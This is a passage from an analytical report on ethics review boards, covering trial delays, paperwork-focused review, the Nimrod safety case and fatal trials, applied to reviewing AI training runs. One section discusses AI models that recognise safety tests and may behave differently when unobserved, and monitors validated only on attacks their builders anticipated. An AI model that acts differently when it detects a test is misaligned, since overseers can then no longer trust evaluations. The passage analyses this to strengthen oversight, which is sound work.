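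Finally, Hunter argues that researchers do other useful work while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly changes. This is plausible where researchers' time is the main limit on how much research gets done. But a drug trial needs months for enrolment and follow-up, and if it starts 77 days late, its results will usually come 77 days late, whatever its investigators did in the meantime.

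Min-Fu Tsan defended the present system in a commentary on Pearce's article. By Pearce's account, Tsan objected that Pearce had no data showing that boards delay trials, and that the single-board rule had in any case ended the delays of using many boards. Tsan added that patients should not mistake a trial for treatment, and that American law already lets dying patients try some unapproved drugs. Pearce (2026) answered with several measured times in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*. These times and the figures from California and New South Wales measure quite different things.

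| Research | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California trials | Application to the board | Board approval | Median 58 or 85 days, depending on campus |
| New South Wales applications | Application to the committee | End of review | Average 77 days, 45 of them with the committee |
| Trauma trial cited by Pearce | Kickoff call | Central board's approval | Median 216 days |
| Stroke trial cited by Pearce | First submission to a regulator | Opening of a trial site | Median 784 days |

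The last two figures include a lot of work by people other than the board. The trauma trial was also unusual, because it enrolled patients too badly injured to consent, and American rules require researchers to consult the community before such a trial. Pearce's best evidence is a project that cut a board's turnaround from 63 days to 18.8 by changing how the board worked, so at least some of the original wait must have been avoidable.

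Pearce cites several studies of the single-board rule that found new bottlenecks and duplicated local reviews. One concluded that the policy had often shifted or increased the burden. Another appeared in 2018, before the Common Rule's requirement took effect, so it can only show what board staff feared would happen. Still, the interviews suggest similar problems, and Tsan's claim that the rule solved the problem looks too strong.

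Pearce argues convincingly that boards cause delay. The reply calls them a "non-trivial contributor", a more modest claim than the original article made. The claim that boards cause more deaths than they prevent is harder to establish because it requires an estimate of the harm they prevent. Whitney, a critic of the system, calls it "a largely data-free zone" in a comment on Scott Alexander's blog. No national database records how many abusive studies boards have turned down, and Whitney knows of no board that keeps its own count.

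In the reply, Pearce imagines a terrorist infecting every member of an ethics board with a fatal disease, and expects that the members would then meet more often and accept more risk. They probably would, since people hurry when delay harms them. But their own danger would be a poor guide to how much risk to allow if the research endangered outsiders with nothing to gain from it, like many potential victims of an AI accident.

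### A test with invented numbers

Under the inequality from the start of the report, reviewing a single training run is worth the wait if the chance of serious harm, times the size of that harm, times the share of it that review prevents, exceeds the cost of delay plus the cost of false refusals. The cost of delay is the number of days the run actually waits times the cost of each day.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company plans a large reinforcement learning run that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Review would prevent 30% of that harm, so its expected benefit is

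0.01 × 0.30 × $10 billion = $30 million.

The run waits 10 days at $2 million a day, about the price of 40,000 chips at $2 an hour, which comes to $20 million. The reviewers also have a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a sound run worth $500 million, which adds about $5 million. The review therefore costs $25 million and comes out $5 million ahead. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | In the example | If lower | Net benefit | If higher | Net benefit |
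|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | $10 billion | $1 billion | −$22 million | $100 billion | +$275 million |
| Chance of serious harm | 1% | 0.1% | −$22 million | 10% | +$276 million |
| Share of harm prevented | 30% | 10% | −$15 million | 60% | +$35 million |
| Days of waiting | 10 | 0 | +$25 million | 60 | −$95 million |
| Sound runs wrongly stopped | 1% | 0% | +$10 million | 10% | −$40 million |

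The result depends on the expected harm, which is the chance of the harm times its size. If the harm would be $100 billion, the company could wait about 147 days before the review stopped being worthwhile. If it would be $1 billion, the review would not be worthwhile even if it took no time, because the false refusals would cost more than the harm prevented.

The first two rows use tenfold ranges because a company may be wrong about the chance or size of a catastrophe by a factor of ten or more, while it can predict a delay to within days or weeks. The result therefore depends mostly on the numbers the company knows least about. People who disagree about whether a review is worth the wait may disagree because they have different views of how dangerous the run is.

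The answer also depends on whose costs are counted. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it will value the review at $3 million but still count $25 million in costs. It would then skip a review that was worthwhile for society as a whole.

### Why waiting is different for a training run

Each staff member at the San Diego board's office handled about 70 new applications in a year, and many boards meet only once a month. An AI company may have just a handful of runs large enough for full review, so it can have reviewers ready when each safety case arrives, and none should have to wait in a queue. But so few runs also give the company little experience from which to estimate the chance of serious harm. Five runs in a row would go well 95% of the time if each had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and still 59% of the time if each had a 10% chance, so five runs without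 serious harm can't rule out a serious risk.

Idle chips make the cost of delay unusually visible because the company is still paying for them. But during a pause like OpenAI's two weeks in August 2026, a company can use many of those chips for something else, so Hunter's point about researchers who turn to other work applies better here than it does to drug trials. The cost of a day's delay is then the value of the planned run minus the value of the substitute. If other work recovers three-quarters of the value in the example, the 10-day wait costs $5 million instead of $20 million.

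Review is less worthwhile when rivals don't wait. The company may lose customers or its technical lead, which raises the cost of each day of delay. A rival may also cause the same harm with a similar run, so stopping the first run prevents less. If the chance of that is 50% in the example, the review prevents 15% of the harm instead of 30%, and its benefit falls to $15 million, which no longer covers its costs. Reviewing faster wouldn't stop the rival's run, which is one argument for making every developer wait. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a pause of this kind, lasting perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model helps to build the next.

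A company can also shorten the wait by starting the review early. Pearce attributes much of the speed of COVID-19 vaccine development to running normally sequential steps in parallel. Reviewers could similarly read a draft safety case while engineers prepare the data and test the training environment. If the review takes 20 days and the engineers need 15 more days anyway, the review delays the run by only 5 days. The reviewers would need to recheck anything that changed after they read the draft. A refusal might also waste some of the preparation, and managers should accept that risk before the review begins, when they have less money at stake.

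## Do boards spend their attention on risk or on paperwork?

Reviewing a study prevents harm only if the reviewers spend the time looking for harm, and many researchers complain that boards spend it on forms. Boards meet in private, so outsiders can rarely check, but a few researchers have recorded meetings, sat in on them or interviewed the people who run them.

### What boards discuss

In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012) recorded 20 meetings at 10 leading American academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009, in which boards reviewed 104 protocols. They read each application to see which of the Common Rule's criteria it did not adequately address, then checked the transcript to see whether the board raised those criteria.

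| Criterion | Applications with a gap | Gaps the board never raised |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Risk weighed against benefit | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

Consent came up in 102 of the 104 reviews, and in 92 the board asked a question about it or wanted a change. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the table, which covers only reviews with a defective application.

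When an application said too little about making the study safer, the board discussed the problem about four times in five, so these numbers don't support the complaint that boards ignore risk. But boards often didn't discuss whether the remaining risk was worth taking. Only 13 of the 104 applications dealt with that question properly, and boards discussed it in 39 of the other 91. In half of all the reviews, neither the applicant nor the board compared risk with benefit. One reason, Lidz said in Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, is that members tend to take the benefit for granted, and it is hard for a board to judge whether a study will teach anyone anything.

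Silence in a meeting doesn't prove that everyone ignored an issue. Lidz and colleagues counted only issues that the application hadn't already settled, since a board has no need to discuss the others. But members may have considered those issues while reading at home, or staff may have dealt with them before the meeting. Rosenfeld adds that a lack of discussion may only mean that the proposal was conventional. Lidz's team did interview board staff about their work on the applications, but took the view that the committee itself should assess these matters. The percentages therefore show only what boards failed to discuss together.

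Lidz was also "consistently impressed" by how thoughtful and serious the discussions were. But the boards had agreed to be recorded and belonged to wealthy institutions, so a typical board that isn't being recorded may do worse.

Boards also tend to ask for changes to consent documents more often than changes to the protocol. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* followed two studies that went to 35 boards in all. Fifteen boards asked for changes to the consent documents, and four asked for changes to the protocol. Of the 65 changes to consent documents, 23 concerned readability, grammar and usage.

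Boards sometimes address risk through their comments on consent. *Ethical issues of informed consent in malaria research proposals* covers 63 studies reviewed by a Thai committee, which raised risk and discomfort in its comments on the consent process for about 40% of the studies. If a board makes researchers mention a painful procedure, some patients will decline it, but it will be just as painful for those who agree. A board that reviews only the consent form has not asked whether the study needs the procedure.

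### How members reach a view

Laura Stark observed hours of deliberations at boards across the United States, and her *Behind Closed Doors* (2011) describes members relying heavily on their own board's past decisions and on their impression of the applicant. Following precedent saves time and treats applicants alike, and it would help explain why a board can seem consistent to its own members while another board decides differently. Impressions matter because a board cannot watch most of the research it approves and has to decide whom to trust. But a well-prepared application is better evidence that the researcher is organized than that the drug is safe, and precedent is least useful for the first study of a new kind.

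For *The Ethics Police?* (2011), Klitzman interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions for two hours each. Many said their boards had little or no power because they were "merely following the regulations". Klitzman doubts this, since boards interpret the same regulations differently. One member called their board powerful, citing the number of consent forms it sent back. One chair said their board could forbid a study but had never done so.

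Interviews show how people describe their work, which may not be how they do it. But the description still matters, because members who believe the rules have already decided whether a risk is acceptable have little reason to explain why they accept it, even though the rules leave that judgment to them.

### Why forms get the attention

Part of the explanation is expertise. In Relias Media's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?*, Lidz points out that a cardiologist reviewing a kidney study probably can't tell what its risks are without help. But the cardiologist, the lawyer and the non-scientist can all improve a sentence in the consent form. A committee with mixed backgrounds will easily drift towards discussing the consent form because it is the one document every member can judge.

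Inspection also pushes boards toward paperwork. An inspector can quickly check whether a form is signed or the meeting minutes record a vote, but would have to redo the review with the right specialists to check whether the board judged a risk well. Klitzman says in IRB Advisor's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions* that accreditors look at the minutes and not at how boards evaluate risks. The federal oversight office usually investigates a particular study after a problem, rather than observing how boards deliberate. Even scholars find procedure easier to study. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that 53% of the papers it covered assessed the structures and protocols of review committees.

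The research shutdowns around 2000 gave American boards good reason to fear inspectors. Between October 1998 and June 2002, the oversight office sent 269 letters to 155 institutions. According to Relias Media's *Common compliance problems*, the letters contained 1,120 citations, of which 1,014 concerned failings in ethics review, and only 13 of the institutions received none. The total does not show how serious the failings were, but a board administrator who read such letters would learn that the government was examining the board's own compliance as well as the conduct of researchers.

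Enforcement has since declined. *OHRP Compliance Oversight Letters* counts 235 letters over the next five years, or about 46 a year, down from about 72. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, later called enforcement "moribund" in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, citing a 2017 inspector general's report. Boards' habits seem to have lasted longer than the inspections. In 2011, Klitzman still described boards as constrained by fear of audits, and thought that an institution's history of audits and shutdowns might explain differences between boards better than local values do. In the introduction to *Regulating Human Research*, Sarah Babb, who served on Boston College's board from 2009, describes managing compliance with federal regulations as a second job for boards, alongside ethical judgment.

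Even when inspectors are lax, boards have more incentive to check paperwork than to look for hazards. A missing signature stays in the file, where anyone can find it years later, and nobody can dispute that it is missing. A missed hazard may injure no one. If it does injure someone, the patient was often already ill, the cause is uncertain, and the board can say that it followed the rules. A sensible administrator with a spare hour will therefore check the signatures, even if everyone at the institution cares more about the patients.

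Reports of harm can also become paperwork. Boards need to hear about unanticipated problems, but a nervous sponsor may send them every bad event. In a hypothetical trial of 2,000 heart patients, half take a new drug. Within a year, 80 patients in the drug group and 50 in the comparison group have heart attacks. The board receives 130 letters, each about one heart patient who had a heart attack, perhaps with no mention of which treatment that patient received. No single letter would alarm the board, but seeing the two totals side by side would, because chance alone would produce so large a gap only about once in a hundred trials. Staff would create the same problem if they forwarded every alert from a training run to a review panel.

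To keep boards from missing criteria, Lidz recommends that the chair keep a checklist to make sure the board addresses and decides each point. He would also let staff handle more of the routine checks on consent and privacy, so that members have time for safety. This seems right, but some boards in the study already had checklists for vulnerable groups, and their members still didn't discuss why a study under review excluded those groups, so putting a subject on a checklist doesn't ensure that members will think about it.

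### The aircraft that was safe on paper

An organisation can reduce even a safety case to paperwork, as the loss of a British military aircraft shows. This should be harder to do with a safety case than with a protocol, because a safety case has to argue for a claim.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that had been in service for over 30 years. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not get to. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

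The Nimrod's original manufacturers prepared the aircraft's safety case under contract. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). It failed to deal properly with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials signed it off during a slide presentation on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

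The underlying error was the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People involved in the work therefore treated the safety case as a "tick-box" exercise, in the words of the Haddon-Cave review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, and the review considered that this should have been a wake-up call.

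Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were so long that readers missed the main dangers, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. They described aircraft as designed, without accounting for decades of wear. Auditors checked how a safety case had been produced, not whether it was right. A former railway inspector had described the same problem to an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail disaster in Britain, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

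Haddon-Cave also saw a danger in how safety cases are argued. An author who starts from the claim "this system is safe" will look for support, and will usually find some. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", keep them short, and have the organisation write them itself, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment.

### Which parts of an AI safety case could go the same way?

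Reviewers of AI training runs are most likely to focus on paperwork instead of risk when they check test results. Suppose a safety case reports that a model had 500 opportunities to sabotage its training environment and took none. A reviewer could confirm that the tests took place and that the number matches the log, but never ask whether the model could tell it was being tested. That question bears on the risk because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

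Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of how a model ordinarily behaves if the model recognised the test. If a model misbehaves at some fixed rate, zero failures in 500 independent trials rule out rates above about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But if its written reasoning shows that it recognised 450 of the trials as tests, only the other 50 might reflect its ordinary behaviour, and zero failures in 50 rule out only rates above about 6%. This tenfold higher limit weakens the safety case, even though every statement in it is still true. The case could be weaker still, because the model may have recognised some of the remaining 50 without writing so.

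Other evidence can lose its value in similar ways. A monitor's detection rate means little if the people who built the monitor also wrote the planted examples, because they will have planted the kinds of attack they had already thought of. A shutdown drill held with notice at eleven on a Tuesday morning doesn't show what happens at night. A network diagram shows how engineers meant to isolate the model and may be out of date by the second week of the run, so relying on it repeats the Nimrod mistake of describing the aircraft as designed rather than as it was.

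A company that has completed many training runs without disaster may likewise assume the next one is "safe anyway" and treat its safety case as a formality, even when the next model is much more capable.

The problem is worse for AI because a language model can write 300 fluent pages in minutes, with every heading the company's template requires, while the Nimrod documents took the manufacturers years to produce. The length and polish of a safety case therefore no longer show that anyone worked hard on it. Companies that ask for these documents, as OpenAI now does in its guidelines, will have to judge them by something else.

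### What the paperwork is good for

Boards still need records. The Common Rule requires minutes that show who attended, what the board did and how members voted. Without them, nobody could hold a board to its earlier reasoning or show that it had approved a study without a quorum. The written record let Haddon-Cave show in detail how the Nimrod safety case had failed. He still recommended keeping safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly.

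But a record helps only if someone in a position to object can read it. Klitzman notes that American boards keep their minutes private and that researchers have no established way to appeal to an outside body. Under those conditions, records protect the board in an audit more than they help anyone challenge its decisions.

Boards' attention to consent is also easier to defend than critics suggest. Asking for consent respects people's right to decide, whether or not it makes a study safer, and it can catch mistakes. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* explains that when researchers skip individual consent, they lose the warning that a high refusal rate would have given them about a bad feature that they and the board had missed. Refusals can provide this warning only if patients understand what they read, and Lidz doubts that an 18-page form protects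 anybody. People outside an AI company who might suffer from a bad training run are not asked for consent, so the company's reviewers have no refusals to learn from.

Safety cases have defenders. Wilkinson, replying to a critical paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson, thought it gave the Nimrod a little too much space and said that published data, for instance from the North Sea, didn't support one of its statements. One notorious failure can't show how often safety cases fail, but there is also little evidence of how often they succeed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism, and observe that hardly anyone has measured whether safety activities of any sort work. They think the useful question is whether safety cases do better than the alternatives, and where.

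### How to tell substantive review from procedural review

The simplest test is to count, from the review file, how many of the reviewers' requests changed the experiment and how many changed only the document. Reviewers who know that someone is counting can inflate the first number by requesting pointless changes. A low number isn't damning by itself, since a good plan may need no changes. But if a panel has reviewed a dozen risky training runs and changed only the wording, it probably isn't examining the risk.

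The reasons for approval are more revealing. "The committee considered the risks and found them reasonable" could be written about any study. "The model cannot reach the internet, because the only open connection goes to the scoring server, and two engineers failed to get past it on 3 June" could turn out to be false, so a critic can challenge it. The record should also include the worst hazard and the reason the benefit justifies the remaining risk from it, the step that the boards in Lidz's recordings most often left out.

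A safety case that lists no weaknesses deserves suspicion. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, tells its inspectors to expect a balanced account that explains uncertainties and potential weaknesses openly, for example in the summary. It also expects the owner to revise the case after modifications and incidents, so a reader can check whether the case has been revised since the last incident.

The remaining test takes one conversation with the engineer on the night shift, who should be able to say which assumptions the safety case makes about the run and what would oblige someone to stop it. Most people at the Nimrod's home base would have failed this test because they did not know the aircraft had a safety case.

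## Do boards catch the studies that go on to hurt people?

We can't tell whether boards stop deadly studies just from how much their reviewers talk about consent forms or risk. The most detailed evidence comes from trials that hurt people after a board had approved them, because official investigators then went through the files. Four of these cases show how boards miss dangers, but not how often, because hardly anyone investigates a trial in which nothing went wrong.

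### Three disasters, 1999 to 2006

Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and medicine. In September 1999 he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where researchers infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. He died four days later. The researchers hoped eventually to treat babies with the fatal form, but the ethicist Arthur Caplan had advised them that the parents of a dying newborn could not consent freely. So they enrolled adults, who could consent but were fairly well and had little to gain.

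The researchers planned to raise the dose in steps and stop if participants reacted badly. When the US Justice Department announced a settlement in 2005, it alleged that earlier participants had reactions that should have ended the study, and that reports to the ethics boards and federal agencies misrepresented those reactions. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys that had received a similar treatment. The institute's director, James Wilson, had founded a company that helped fund the institute's research, and he and the university both held shares in it. The university and a partner hospital paid a total of about $1 million without admitting the allegations.

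Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University, volunteered in 2001 for a study of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. She inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug that no longer had FDA approval. Her lungs failed, and she died about a month later. The researcher, Alkis Togias, had looked for evidence of harm in standard sources, including the PubMed database. PubMed then reached back only to the 1960s, and doctors had linked hexamethonium to lung damage in the 1950s. The board accepted his search. The federal oversight office later found that Hopkins boards approved most new studies without discussing them individually at a full meeting. The first volunteer had developed a cough that lasted about a week, a warning that Togias did not report to the board before he continued.

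In March 2006, eight healthy men joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system, at a private research unit in a London hospital. Two received a placebo. The six who received the drug all had multiple organ failure, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, though they survived. Britain's medicines regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial on evidence that monkeys tolerated a dose 500 times higher. Later laboratory work suggested that the monkeys were a poor guide because some of their immune cells lack the receptor the drug acts on.

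TeGenero, the company behind the drug, called the side effects "unpredicted" in a statement quoted in The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. That description is fair, but it doesn't excuse the timetable. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, and the men fell ill within about an hour and a half, so a reaction in the first man came too late to protect most of the others. CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that an expert panel under the immunologist Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to only one person, then waiting. Nobody needed to foresee the reaction to see the advantage of this precaution, which would probably have put one man in intensive care instead of six.

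### What the committee saw in Rennes

Duff's panel focused on the science, and a critic quoted in Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* complained that the trial itself still needed investigating. French inspectors examined the reviewers' work in much more depth after a death in Rennes ten years later.

The Portuguese company Bial developed a drug, BIA 10-2474, that it hoped would relieve chronic pain. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. Bial hired Biotrial, a research company in Rennes, to test the drug on healthy volunteers. By the end of 2015, 84 people had taken single doses of up to 100 mg or daily doses of up to 20 mg without serious harm.

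In January 2016, six more volunteers began taking 50 mg a day, alongside two on a placebo. One of the six fell ill on the fifth day and went to hospital that evening. At eight the next morning, Biotrial's staff gave the other seven volunteers their sixth dose. About an hour later, a Biotrial doctor rang the hospital to ask about the sick volunteer, who had deteriorated around dawn and later died. Four others developed neurological symptoms, and two of them still had problems with memory or coordination when they left hospital.

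The government's inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016), reconstructed what the ethics committee had done in *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation*. The committee met twice in the summer of 2015 and asked several good questions, but two of them had little effect.

One of the committee's questions was about cannabis. The protocol required a negative drug test but excluded only fairly heavy cannabis users, and the committee asked Biotrial to explain how the two rules fitted together. The question was sensible, but Biotrial responded by deleting the exclusion, which was the only rule about volunteers' cannabis habits. The trial drug acts on the same system in the brain as cannabis. Bial maintained that the drug test and a general rule on drug abuse made selection stricter, and there is no evidence that cannabis contributed to the accident.

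The committee also asked to check the information sheets for the later parts of the trial once the doses were known. Biotrial declined, citing its very tight schedule. Two days later, the committee unanimously approved the trial.

Neither the board nor the medicines agency, ANSM, commented on how the doses would rise. ANSM's reviewers had used an outdated version of the agency's assessment form. According to d'Autume and Duhamel, the current version would have made them take a position on the expected level of risk and on whether volunteers should receive the drug one after another. In this case, using the current form might have drawn attention to the danger.

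An expert committee that ANSM set up after the accident found the dose plan clearly problematic. From animal data, Bial could have expected 10 to 40 mg to block the enzyme completely, but in the volunteers 5 mg was almost enough. ANSM's *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire (CSST) «Inhibiteurs de la FAAH»* (2016) explains that nobody could have known this when the trial was approved, but that Bial and Biotrial should have revised the plan as human results came in. Instead, the daily dose doubled three times, from 2.5 to 20 mg, and then rose to 50 mg.

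Bial had a reason for thinking 50 mg a day was safe. At 10 mg a day, the drug built up to about 1.7 times the level of a single dose. If the same held at 50 mg, the volunteers' exposure would resemble that from a single dose of

50 × 1.7 = 85 mg,

and people had taken 100 mg at once without trouble. However, the body may clear the drug more slowly at high doses, in which case the calculation fails. Blood measurements from the 20 mg group might have given a warning, but they were not ready when the companies chose the next dose, and the protocol did not require them to wait.

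The protocol also lacked an adequate stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which the trial must halt. It required a pause in raising the dose if at least four of a group's eight volunteers had severe reactions of the same kind. Two of the eight were on a placebo, so four of the six who took the drug would have had to react this way. "Severe" meant that a volunteer could not carry out normal activities. The protocol had no rule for reactions that threatened a volunteer's life or put them in hospital. When the first volunteer went to hospital, the approved plan did not require anyone to withhold the next morning's dose.

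Biotrial's staff told the inspectors that they had expected the man to come back and that nobody had asked the question. The inspectors judged that Biotrial had failed in its duty to protect the volunteers, since its own transfer letter had mentioned a possible link with the drug. Biotrial replied that it had broken no specific rule and that the hospital should have kept it informed. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016) reported that the companies stopped dosing that afternoon but did not tell the authorities for another three days. Nobody knows whether the other volunteers would have avoided harm without the sixth dose.

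### Why reviewers missed the danger

The four cases have overlapping causes.

| Cause | Gelsinger | Roche | London | Rennes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence withheld or not found | Reports allegedly misdescribed earlier reactions | Search missed papers from the 1950s | – | Errors in the drug's dossier |
| Missing expertise | – | Reviewers did not know the drug's history | New type of drug that few people understood | – |
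| Conflict of interest | Director and university held shares | – | – | Committee dealt mainly with one company |
| Flawed design accepted | – | Little evidence that inhaling the drug was safe | Volunteers dosed minutes apart | Steep dose steps, no rule for serious reactions |
| Warning signs ignored | Reactions in earlier participants | First volunteer's cough | – | First volunteer in hospital |

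Three of the trials produced a warning after approval and before the last people received the drug. The London trial produced none because the staff had treated everyone in little more than an hour. A board that only reads a protocol in advance cannot see such warnings, but it can require the protocol to state what counts as a warning, who must be told and what must then stop. The Rennes committee did not require this. Such a plan is still not enough if nobody follows it or the reports are false, as the Justice Department alleged in the Gelsinger case.

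Boards can also lack evidence because an applicant who honestly overlooks a paper will not tell them about it. In Rennes, the expert committee found that a figure in the dossier lacked the bar for gabapentin, the established drug that Bial's compound, BIA 10-2474, had been compared with. In the original data, gabapentin reduced a sign of pain in mice by 76%, while the highest dose of BIA 10-2474 reduced it by 41%. The missing bar was evidence about the compound's benefit, which a board has to weigh against its risks. Bernard Bégaud, who led the expert committee, told AFP that such a drug should at least have a chance of being useful. He added that the rules "generally seem to have been respected" although common sense had not, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

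The conflict of interest in Rennes was subtler than the one in Pennsylvania. The inspectors found no financial ties between the committee's members and Biotrial, although one member's declaration of interests was missing from the committee's files. But 55 of the 72 drug protocols the committee had reviewed in three years came from Biotrial, and the committee's website told people who wanted to join early drug trials to contact the company. The inspectors thought this familiarity could make the committee less vigilant. The committee's members were also volunteers, supported by a half-time secretary and a half-time scientific assistant, and they had handled 172 requests of all kinds in 2014.

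The same failings occur in less famous cases. Kutz's testimony to Congress, *Human Subjects Research* (2009), describes a man who died in 2002 in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants were told about them. The lead researcher had repeatedly left the trial to a man with no American licence to practise medicine.

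### How much of this is hindsight?

Investigators who know that a volunteer's brain was damaged will search the old files for brain damage, and they will usually find some. Bégaud's committee described this problem at the start of its discussion of the animal studies. Researchers give animals enormous doses to provoke harm, so after almost any accident someone can find an animal with a matching injury. If one animal in 100 develops a brain abnormality by chance, a programme with 300 animals has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

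The files on BIA 10-2474 recorded damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain also affected in the volunteers, in two mice and a rat on very high doses. The committee noted that such damage is fairly common in rodent studies, and concluded that nothing in the animal data had ruled out testing the drug on people. Readers who know what happened to the volunteers will find it hard to believe that the damage in those three animals meant so little in 2015.

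One way to guard against hindsight is to compare a plan with others written at about the same time. D'Autume and Duhamel did this for Rennes. They found other protocols that would have paused dose increases when a third of the volunteers had severe reactions, instead of half, and at least one trial of a similar drug that required a pause after a single serious reaction. These comparisons don't depend on knowing that someone died, so they show that the missing rule was a real weakness. The brain damage in three rodents, however, was probably not a warning that reviewers should have caught.

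Still, the inspectors did not think the committee should have refused the trial. The protocol broke no rules and resembled many others, and they doubted that a committee could easily demand more than published guidance and normal practice required. So a board can do its job as the rules define it and still approve a trial that lacks an obvious safeguard.

### An invented device and three real boards

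Undercover tests avoid hindsight bias, because the testers know what is wrong with a proposal before anyone reviews it. GAO ran one between January 2008 and March 2009. Its investigators invented a company and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of significant-risk devices. The investigators forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, wrote a vague protocol using information from the internet, and sent the protocol to three commercial boards.

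Two of the boards asked for material the investigators could not supply. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol, and the other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record the incisions. An employee of one board later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

The remaining board approved it unanimously, calling the device "probably very safe". Its members had not seen the animal results, and they accepted a claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though a quick search of the FDA's database would have shown this was false. They had asked for a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade education could read. ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the board as Coast IRB in Colorado. Coast said it had relied on its members' professional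 credentials to protect the system. It soon announced that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

Three boards are too few to estimate how often boards approve dangerous studies. One approval in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. The investigators also picked boards that asked for relatively little initial paperwork, which may have made an approval more likely. Kutz mentions the false FDA clearance only in connection with Coast, so the three boards may not have reviewed identical applications.

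Even so, the two boards that were not fooled had asked to see evidence, while Coast had accepted a description of it. None of the three questioned the forged CV or licence, so the two careful boards checked the science well but the applicant no better than Coast did. It would be easy to repeat this kind of test on a panel that reviews AI training runs by secretly submitting a safety case with a known flaw.

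GAO's investigators also set up a fake board, with a mailbox instead of an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The health department registered the board without checking that it existed. The department had three employees to review about 300 registrations and 300 related applications a month.

### Small risks that look large

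Boards also make the opposite mistake of overestimating risk. *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* (Shah et al., 2004) asked 188 board chairs to rate the risk to children of common medical procedures. A single blood draw was the only procedure that most chairs rated as minimal risk, and 19% did not give it that rating. For an allergy skin test, in which a nurse pricks the skin with tiny amounts of possible allergens, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than a minor increase.

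These labels matter because, under the American rules, a local board cannot on its own approve a study that exposes children to more than a minor increase over minimal risk unless the children might benefit directly. About a quarter of the chairs would therefore have blocked a study that used an ordinary allergy test solely to gain knowledge, or sent it to the federal government. Shah and colleagues concluded that some of the ratings contradicted the available data on risk. They surveyed individual chairs, so a full board might have corrected some of these answers.

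Boards often worry that questions about rape, abuse or other trauma will distress the people who answer them. Yeater and colleagues (2012), in *Trauma and Sex Surveys Meet Minimal Risk Standards*, gave 504 undergraduates either a survey on trauma and sex or tests of vocabulary and reasoning. Those who took the survey reported slightly more negative emotion, but also more positive emotion and greater benefit from taking part. Both groups rated everyday sources of stress as more distressing than the study. In *Does It Hurt to Ask?* (2015), Jaffe and colleagues combined results from more than 70,000 participants in trauma research and found that some people feel distress, but it is rarely extreme, and most do not regret taking part. People who expect to find such questions unbearable may decline to answer them, so these results do not prove that the questions are harmless for everyone.

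Board members may judge danger by how easily they can picture it. Most people can picture a child's fear of needles or a survivor's painful memories more easily than an antibody setting off immune cells throughout the body. Members who judge this way would worry too much about surveys and too little about new drugs. That would explain both kinds of error, though none of these studies tested it.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

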